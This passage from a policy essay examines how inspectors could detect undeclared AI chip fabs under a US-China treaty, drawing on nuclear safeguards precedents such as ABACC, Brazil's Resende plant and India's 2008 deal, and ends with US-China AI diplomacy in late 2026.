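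The nearest equivalent might be a piece of a wafer. An immersion scanner cannot print repeating lines closer together than about 80 nanometres in one exposure. If inspectors find a broken wafer with lines 40 nanometres apart, somebody used a more advanced process, such as repeated exposures. But the operator might have brought the wafer in from elsewhere to study it. Operators can also remove wafers far more easily than invisible dust.

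An AI chip missing from the register could also be a sign of an undeclared fab. If every legal chip made after a certain date had a number that was hard to forge, an unregistered one would show that somebody had made it secretly or taken it from a legal fab. This would work only for new chips, because millions of older ones are already in use. It would also fail if the state kept its secret chips in a guarded data centre.

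### Signs of an undeclared fab

Without a single decisive trace, inspectors would depend on several weaker signs. Ordinary industry can produce all of them:

| Sign | What it can show | Ordinary explanation | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images** | New buildings, cooling equipment and gas tanks | Display, solar and memory factories look similar | A trial on data centres, not fabs |
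| **Electricity** | A heavy load, day and night | Cold stores, cryptocurrency mines and other nonstop industries | Estimates for data centres |
| **Ultrapure water** | Large-scale washing of wafers | Display and drug factories use it too | No trial in the main AI proposals |
| **Gases and chemicals** | Which production steps a plant could carry out | Display and solar factories buy many of the same ones | No trial in the main AI proposals |
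| **Staff movements** | Specialists joining an unlikely employer | Ordinary job changes | Feasibility ratings, not trials |
| **Whistleblowers** | The location and purpose of a secret site | Mistakes, grudges or forged evidence | Used in other fields, but never under a chip treaty |
| **Chips found in use** | How advanced the process is, and sometimes who made the chip | Old stock or smuggled chips | Used on Huawei products |

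*How to Catch a GPU* reports a satellite trial in which a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart think satellites could detect fab construction, and rate this as highly feasible within a year, but they warn that even data centres are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

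A small chip line could also draw less than 10 megawatts. Suppose each wafer takes 1,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 8 cubic metres of water, plausible round figures for a large modern chipmaker. A line that finished 1,000 wafers a month would draw about 2 megawatts and use about 270 cubic metres of water a day. Inside a display factory that already drew 60 megawatts and used 20,000 cubic metres a day, it would add 3.5 percent to electricity use and 1.3 percent to water use. A busy month for displays could raise both by as much. Small lines are less efficient, but even at three times the power per wafer, this one would draw only about 6 megawatts.

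Purchases can be more specific evidence of a fab. Silane, a gas used to deposit silicon films, is also common in display and solar factories, but a plant without an immersion scanner has little reason to buy immersion photoresist. Baker suggests monitoring fab suppliers' sales for undeclared customers. This works best if the suppliers are abroad, because a government hiding a fab can tell its own chemical companies to falsify their accounts.

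Staff movements are hard to follow at scale. Scher and colleagues count about a million employees at the main AI hardware companies, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial. They suggest that monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals. An inspectorate could still notice if several lithography engineers left a toolmaker for a display company in the same year.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a particular room is used for, which the other sources usually cannot. They also take great risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's secret nuclear work to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. The 2025 draft would ban retaliation, cancel secrecy agreements that prevent reporting, and offer informants and their families asylum. It would protect suppliers and contractors as well as employees, including someone who delivered chemicals to a hidden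 fab. These protections would do little for an informant who could not leave the country.

Taking chips apart is the method with the best record. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how outsiders learned a lot about China's chipmaking from a 7-nanometre chip in a Huawei phone. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die made by TSMC, which was not supposed to supply Huawei. Analysts can sometimes identify a chip's maker this way, but they cannot tell from one chip how many others exist. A hidden line that copied a legal fab's design and process would also be hard to recognise from its chips.

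### Combining weak signs

The IAEA faces a similar problem and compares information from states' reports, its inspectors and other sources, such as the press. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states with this information. Krawec considered AI models and computing hardware, not fabs, but part of the analysis applies to fabs too.

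Krawec discusses three examples in detail and rates a database of public information as the most feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country and plant and estimates its relevance, then analysts confirm or discard it. A version for chips could include job advertisements, patents and building permits. Krawec rates voluntary reports by AI developers as moderately feasible. Detailed inventories of data-centre hardware are the least feasible, because they need an authority that can compel companies to provide them.

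Comparing sources matters because secret fabs would be rare. Suppose a country has 200 factories with clean rooms, and one contains a hidden AI chip line. A certain sign has an 80 percent chance of appearing at a factory with a hidden line and a 5 percent chance at one without. The sign would appear at about ten factories without a hidden line, so a factory that showed it would have only about a 7 percent chance of containing one. If a second, independent sign that was equally reliable appeared at the same factory, the chance would rise to about 56 percent.

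This assumes the two signs are independent. Electricity and water use are not, because both rise when a factory expands for ordinary reasons. A chemical delivery and a whistleblower's report would be a better combination, as long as the report was not based on the delivery.

### An invented case: the display factory

Suppose a treaty is in force and a state has declared that one of its factories makes displays and has no scanners. A driver for a chemical distributor tells the inspectorate that he delivers immersion photoresist there every few weeks. Display makers don't normally need it, because they print much coarser patterns on glass.

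The inspectors decide to check other sources before questioning the state, because questions would warn it and might expose the driver. Satellite images show a two-year-old annex with unusually large air-handling equipment. The company has advertised for engineers who can align repeated exposures, and its electricity use has risen by 3 percent. A new display line would explain the annex and the increased electricity use, but not the photoresist or the advertisements.

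Next, they have to decide whether to ask the state or visit the site. Asking first gives an honest state a chance to clear things up, while visiting without asking is more likely to surprise a dishonest one. They ask what the annex is for and do not mention the photoresist. Under the 2025 draft, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge such a concern and five days to explain.

On the fifth day the state replies that the annex makes tiny headset displays on silicon wafers instead of glass, using two dry scanners that the company forgot to register. Such displays exist, so the answer is plausible. But dry scanners do not explain the immersion photoresist, so instead of accepting a corrected declaration, the inspectors request access with 24 hours' notice and watch the exits.

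Inside, they find the two dry scanners and a locked room, which the manager says is used for army work. The inspectors only need to know whether the room holds an immersion scanner or has held one. Under managed access, the operator may cover screens, labels and small equipment, but nothing large enough to be a scanner. If the state still objects, the inspectors could offer to seal the door and measure the room's power and water use for a week. This would reveal less about the army's work, but would miss a scanner that was switched off.

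After two days of talks, the state opens the room. It is empty except for yellow lights, a separate foundation with fresh bolt holes and a capped pipe for ultrapure water. In a waste container nearby, the inspectors find a broken wafer with lines 40 nanometres apart. Because the inspectors asked first, the state had enough time to remove a machine while it prepared its answer.

The inspectors can report that someone equipped the room for lithography and that the state has not explained the wafer or the photoresist, but they cannot report that the room produced AI chips. Their most urgent task is to find the machine, since it could be printing chips somewhere else. They would check toolmakers' accounts for a missing set of optics and ask to visit other factories owned by the same company.

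If the state had refused to open the room, the inspectors could no longer have said that the declaration was complete. The refusal would not have proved that the state had a scanner, because it might really have been protecting military work. A treaty should therefore set out the consequences of a refusal in advance. In the 2025 draft, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, demanding that the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. China or the United States could block these measures too.

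### Could a state hide the whole supply chain?

Scher and Thiergart judge that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They expect the narrow supply chain to make it feasible to prevent covert production for years. *How to Catch a GPU* similarly argues that any fab able to make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to be covert. Smaller fabs will start to matter if treaties have to restrict ever smaller amounts of computing power, but the paper predicts that hidden data centres will become hard to find before hidden fabs do.

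Barnett also thinks new chip production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A method that needed no giant fab would make production harder to track, but Barnett considers it speculative and unlikely in the near term. The 2025 draft would nevertheless ban research into new ways of making untracked chips.

These arguments are strong against a completely separate supply chain, with its own toolmakers, chemicals and fabs. But a state with a legal chip industry wouldn't need one. It could take a few scanners from a domestic toolmaker, put them in a closed room and have a legal fab next door do the etching and deposition. Wafers, chemicals and engineers would already be on site.

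Inspectors could miss part of a chipmaker's production if they checked one building and treated a connected one as a separate factory. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, an overhead track can carry wafers between two fabs in China that belong to SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, which makes them "effectively one fab". Only one of the two is on the US Entity List. The link is not secret, and it does not prove that SMIC has a hidden production line.

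A hidden line could also be small. Ten scanners as weak as the home-built one in the earlier example would finish 1,440 wafers a month and yield about 200,000 good dies a year, twice Baker's upper figure for a serious violation. If the legal fabs on the site finished 50,000 wafers a month, the hidden line would add less than 3 percent to the site's output. Its chips would still need memory and packaging, which would give inspectors two more chances to notice the line.

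Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, before reports of Chinese immersion scanners in production. Their judgement still seems right for a state that depends on foreign scanners. It is less convincing for a state whose own toolmakers deliver twenty scanners a year, because inspectors would have to rely on that state's records. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging domestic supply chain, but still consider it quite feasible to monitor existing production.

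A trial could help settle the disagreement. A willing country could set up a few scanners in one of twenty chip and display factories and challenge inspectors to find them using only the access a treaty would allow. If the inspectors usually failed, Scher and Thiergart's confidence would be hard to defend where states have their own toolmakers. If they usually succeeded, the signs that led them to the scanners would matter, because a real cheat would try to suppress those first.

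Records from China would also help, because inspectors would need to know how many scanners and spare modules its toolmakers have made, and whether fabs can keep the scanners running without foreign parts and photoresist. Governments could check what their intelligence services knew about China's EUV prototype before Reuters reported it. If those services had missed a machine nearly the size of a factory floor for most of a year, they could not be relied on to find ten smaller ones inside a working fab.

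## Moving states from one system to the other

Inspectors cannot search for a hidden fab in China or the United States until both governments agree to let them in. Governments agreed to such searches by nuclear inspectors in stages, and usually wanted something in return.

### What states got in return

Under the NPT, non-nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted comprehensive safeguards in exchange for recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help in obtaining it. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil joined in 1998 assuming that it would never have to accept more safeguards than it already had, and that it could keep and expand its nuclear plants. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that enrichment technology be sold only to countries that already had working plants, this revived Brazil's old complaint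 that the system protected the advantages of rich countries. If the parties to a chip treaty expect to give inspectors wider access later, they should write that into the first agreement, or some of them will treat the addition as a broken promise.

The nuclear-weapon states also made a concession. In December 1967, while other countries were complaining that only their industries would have to admit inspectors, the United States and Britain offered to open civilian plants of their own. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary-offer agreements, from Britain's in 1978 to China's in 1989. Each state lists plants that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency chooses a few of them. The inspections helped to answer the complaint by exposing some American and British companies to the same inconvenience as their foreign competitors. They cannot show that a nuclear-weapon state is not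 making weapons, since everyone knows that it has them.

Suppliers pressed other states to accept comprehensive safeguards. In 1978 the US Congress made them a condition of major nuclear exports, which ended American supplies to Argentina and Brazil. Other suppliers still asked for safeguards only on what they sold. In April 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their rules, agreed to require comprehensive safeguards for significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Squassoni and Fite date the requirement to 1995, when the parties to the NPT endorsed the same condition. The rule exempted existing contracts, and Russia later built two reactors for India under a 1988 deal.

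Refusing supplies can also backfire. Argentine officials said the American law of 1978 contributed to their decision to build an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which they finished in 1983. Supply conditions work best on a state that still needs the goods and has no time to replace them. China still needs foreign scanners, but export controls have already given it a strong reason to build its own.

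### How Argentina and Brazil made the change

Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and by the mid-1980s each had developed its own enrichment technology. Item-specific safeguards covered what they had bought abroad. In 1979 Brazil's military government started a secret programme outside those safeguards. The navy developed centrifuges, the air force worked on laser enrichment, and the army planned a graphite reactor well suited to making plutonium for weapons. José Sarney, Brazil's president from 1985 to 1990, confirmed in 2005 that the military had sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina.

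After Argentina and Brazil returned to civilian rule, their presidents issued a series of joint declarations on nuclear policy, beginning at Foz do Iguaçu in 1985. Brazil's President Sarney visited Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant in 1987, and the next year he arranged for Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, to see Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar. The presidents took no measurements, but each government showed its rival a sensitive plant that international inspectors could not enter. In September 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, exposed a secret nuclear test site at an air force base and shovelled earth into the shaft. That November the two governments created a common accounting system, began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International.

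A bilateral treaty of July 1991 made the arrangement permanent. It banned all nuclear explosives, because nobody could tell a peaceful one from a weapon, and set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). *Regional Arrangements* (Marzo, 2004), written by one of ABACC's senior officers, describes its work. ABACC opened in July 1992 and had both countries' first inventories by September. Each country provides about thirty inspectors, who inspect plants in the other country. They have other jobs in their own country's nuclear institutions, and ABACC calls them up when it needs them. In 2003 they made 108 inspections across 76 sites. ABACC's yearly budget was $3 million, not counting the inspectors' salaries or equipment. By 2025 it had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced, according to Marzo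 (2025).

Two neighbours who inspect each other may not convince outsiders, who can suspect them of covering for one another. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA therefore signed a four-party agreement in December 1991, published as INFCIRC/435, which took effect on 4 March 1994. The IAEA checks ABACC's findings with its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions, although the two inspectorates share equipment and try not to duplicate work.

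The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) largely follows INFCIRC/153, with some important differences. It covers nuclear material in "all nuclear activities", whereas INFCIRC/153 covers only peaceful ones. It also places submarine fuel under special procedures agreed with the IAEA, while INFCIRC/153 allows that fuel to leave safeguards.

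Under Article 23, the older safeguards agreements remained in force when the four parties signed the new one. The IAEA suspended safeguards under them only once the new agreement was in force, and it first had to consult any supplier state that was party to the older agreement. Safeguards under the agreement with West Germany continued until October 1998, more than four years after the new agreement took effect. The promise not to use supplied items for any military purpose still applies, even though the new agreement prohibits only nuclear explosives.

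At the end of 2003, almost ten years after the agreement took effect, 49 of the technical annexes for individual sites were in force and negotiators were still working on 12 others. The two countries also did not go on to the third system, the Additional Protocol, which neither had signed by 2005. The Arms Control Association explains that ABACC is no substitute for the Protocol because it only administers the accounts of nuclear material. A Brazilian diplomat said in 2004 that an open democracy with a good record did not need the Protocol.

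The precedent shows that rivals with home-built technology can inspect each other once they want to end a competition, but it provides much less evidence that inspections can help them decide to end it. Another article in Nuclear Engineering International recounts that scholars have credited the end of the rivalry to democracy, economic liberalisation, confidence-building and the psychology of the leaders. It adds that the two governments had been drawing closer since around 1970, partly because they both disliked the international non-proliferation rules. Their competition never became an arms race (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Neither country had a bomb to give up, and by 1990 their civilian leaders had their own reasons to rein in the military programmes. The United States and China, by contrast, are competing hard over AI, and neither has decided to stop.

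### Screened centrifuges at Resende

Disputes over access continued under comprehensive safeguards. In April 2004 Brazil kept IAEA inspectors from seeing much of a new enrichment plant at Resende. It wanted to hide the plant's centrifuges, which its navy had designed, behind screens. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil claimed that the centrifuges were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier machines, and offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, as well as the surrounding area.

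Inspectors at centrifuge plants can usually enter the hall within two hours of asking. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would be too short to cover the parts it wanted to protect, chiefly the magnetic bearings. Others suspected that the screens hid a foreign design that Brazil had obtained covertly, though nobody has confirmed this. Palmer and Milhollin warned in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004) that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran, whose secret enrichment work had recently come to light.

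Inspectors returned in October and saw pipes and valves but not the rest of the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that in late November the IAEA's Director General announced an agreement in principle, which he expected to allow credible inspections and still protect Brazil's commercial secrets. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first section of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later sections. The IAEA added seals and surveillance at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the centrifuges. Brazil formally opened the plant on 6 May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

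Chip inspectors could make a similar bargain. Fabs could cover parts of their existing scanners, while toolmakers would have to design new machines with a counter and a window through which inspectors could read the serial numbers of the main modules. Toolmakers would find this much easier before mass production than after.

### India's list of civilian plants

In 2008 India got nuclear supplies without accepting comprehensive safeguards. It divided its nuclear programme into civilian and military parts, and agreed to put 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building under safeguards by 2014. The IAEA's Board approved an item-specific agreement in August, and in September the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the group's 1992 rule. India chose which plants to put under safeguards, and left out the Kalpakkam reactors and Dhruva.

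India had drawn up the plan in 2006 and added the reactors in phases until 2014. Supporters of the deal could say that inspectors gained access to eight power reactors they would otherwise never have entered. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors use 300, leaving 100 for military plants. If it imports the 300 tonnes, all 400 tonnes of its own uranium are available for military plants, and every safeguarded reactor can still pass inspection.

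Squassoni and Fite warned in 2005, when the United States first proposed the deal, that it threatened the basic bargain of the NPT. India would get peaceful nuclear cooperation without giving up its weapons, an option Argentina and Brazil had not had.

A chip treaty that copied India's list would have the same weakness. Suppose China listed the fabs that depend on foreign scanners and in return received spare parts and photoresist for them. It could then send its own toolmakers' scanners, and whatever photoresist its own firms could make, to unlisted fabs. A partial list would still be better than no inspections, but the supplier states should offer less for it than for a complete one.

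### A possible order of steps for chips

Argentina and Brazil moved from declarations to visits and then to a full inventory. The table adapts that order to chips as an illustration. No government has adopted it as a plan.

| Step | What happens | What it needs from the step before | Closest event in Argentina and Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Keep supplier records** | Toolmakers preserve sales, servicing and scrapping records for every advanced scanner | Nothing from China, only agreement among the supplier states | Item-specific safeguards continued during the talks |
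| **2. Exchange declarations** | Each side lists its scanners, fabs and toolmakers | Supplier records, to check the entries for foreign machines | Joint declarations, 1985–1990 |
| **3. Trial visits** | Each side visits a few of the other's plants and tests counters and covers | A declared floor plan and machine count to compare with the building | Presidents' visits, 1987–1988, and reciprocal inspections from 1990 |
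| **4. Full inventory** | Inspectors verify every declared tool, fab and toolmaker | Procedures that operators have already accepted in the trials | First inventories in 1992, four-party agreement in 1994 |
| **5. Access to undeclared sites** | Inspectors follow up inconsistencies anywhere in the country | A verified inventory, so that a missing machine or an unexplained delivery stands out | None: neither country had signed the Additional Protocol by 2005 |

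The trial visits could work like the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers. The United States might offer a fab in Arizona and China one in Shanghai, and each side would choose which of the other's offered plants to visit first. The visits would show whether a wafer counter works, how long a count takes and which rooms the operators most want to close to visitors, though two fabs would reveal little about total chip production.

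Supplier records matter most at the fourth step. Suppose the CTS estimate is right and Chinese fabs have bought 343 immersion scanners from ASML. China declares 320 and reports that it has scrapped the other 23. If ASML has kept its records up to date, inspectors can check when its engineers last serviced each of the 23 and whether anyone ordered parts for them afterwards. If the records stopped three years earlier, inspectors have to rely on China's account of what has happened since. At the output assumed earlier for an advanced scanner, those 23 machines could support about 3 million good dies a month. Nobody can recreate the missing service history later, so any error would stay in the opening inventory.

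Article 23 of the four-party agreement suggests a safeguard against this. Suppliers would keep reporting until inspectors had verified the full inventory, not just until the new treaty took effect. Even then, the original conditions of sale would still apply to the foreign machines.

A joint inspectorate like ABACC could carry out the first visits, but choosing inspectors would be a problem in a way it was not for ABACC. ABACC prefers to send people who work in the same kind of plant, because they know what to look for. In the chip industry, that could mean sending an Intel engineer into a fab run by SMIC, its Chinese competitor. The two countries might instead use government specialists and retired engineers, and ask inspectors from third countries to enter the most sensitive rooms.

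The parties could also stop halfway, as Argentina and Brazil have by not adopting the Additional Protocol. Trial visits to a few showpiece fabs would suit both governments but verify very little. A first agreement should therefore set dates for the later steps and specify what each side loses if it does not take them.

### Equal duties

Under the NPT, the strongest powers kept their weapons and other states accepted inspections. China would hardly agree to such an arrangement for chips, with inspectors in SMIC's fabs and none in Intel's. Agreements between two rivals are a more useful precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari,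 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral treaties did. These percentages describe what negotiators chose and don't measure how well it worked.

Identical terms would put different shares of each country's chip supply under inspection. China makes its AI chips at home, while most American AI chips are made in Taiwan, on machines from the Netherlands. If inspectors could enter only American and Chinese territory, they would see most of China's production but little of the production that supplies the United States. China would probably insist that the agreement also cover Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a bilateral deal would soon need several more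 signatories.

Exceptions would have to be equal too, and they tend to spread from one country to another. The United States reserved the right to exclude places of national-security importance from its Additional Protocol. Brazilian officials then suggested that any protocol Brazil signed would contain a similar exclusion. If the United States kept its military chip lines out of an agreement, China could exempt its own, and each side could then hide production in its exempt fabs.

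Export relief is the most obvious thing the United States and its allies could offer in return, as in the nuclear bargain, where states that accepted comprehensive safeguards could buy reactors and fuel. But a country can keep using a lithography scanner for many years after leaving the agreement. Supplier states could therefore start with relief they can withdraw, such as servicing, spare parts and photoresist, and consider new scanners only after the full inventory. Offering relief in stages would give China more reason to take both the first step and the later ones.

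The nuclear timetable is too slow for chips. Almost thirty years passed between the signing of the NPT and the Additional Protocol, and Argentina and Brazil took more than eight years to get from their first declaration to the four-party agreement. In eight years, a Chinese toolmaker delivering twenty immersion scanners a year would add 160 machines that no foreign supplier had recorded. But most of the South American delay was political. ABACC had both countries' inventories within about two months of opening, so two governments that had already decided to cooperate might complete the early steps in a year or two, and work on supplier records could start before they decided.

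### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

Some AI company leaders and researchers have called for an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) explains why this model may disappoint them. Governments founded the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI will become a comparable threat. The IAEA also cannot punish anyone, so enforcement depends on the great powers, which may block it or change their minds. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. After the chemical weapons inspectorate found that Syria had broken its obligations, Russia prevented stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the inspectorate did not open an official investigation.

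This criticism is most damaging for an agreement between the United States and China, because either could be the violator. Even a perfect count of scanners would not force a great power to give one up. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also raise practical difficulties. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate could struggle to hire and keep the people it needs.

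Krawec takes no side on whether to create a new agency, but replies that critics usually reject the analogy for the organisation as a whole rather than for each tool. Many of the methods do not need a new agency. Two governments can exchange declarations, compare them with suppliers' records and send inspectors to each other's plants, as Argentina and Brazil did before the IAEA joined them. Counting scanners also raises fewer difficult questions than judging whether a model is dangerous, though the parties would still have to agree on how many chips to allow. An inspectorate that counts wafers can recruit from the chip industry instead of competing for AI researchers.

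The reply works for the methods but does not solve the problem of enforcement. In a bilateral agreement, the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying. Argentina and Brazil wrote this into their 1991 treaty, which lets either country suspend or end the agreement after a serious breach by the other. The threat deters cheating only if inspections reveal a breach early enough for the injured side to catch up. Wasil thinks even a temporary agreement would be worthwhile if it lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

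### Diplomacy in late 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

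On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

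On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). On 20 November, Bessent said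 the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. None of the commitments announced by late November covers fabs, chipmaking tools or inspections. The dialogue gives officials a place to raise these subjects. They could start small, by exchanging counts of immersion scanners, which the Dutch and Japanese governments could check against their own export records.
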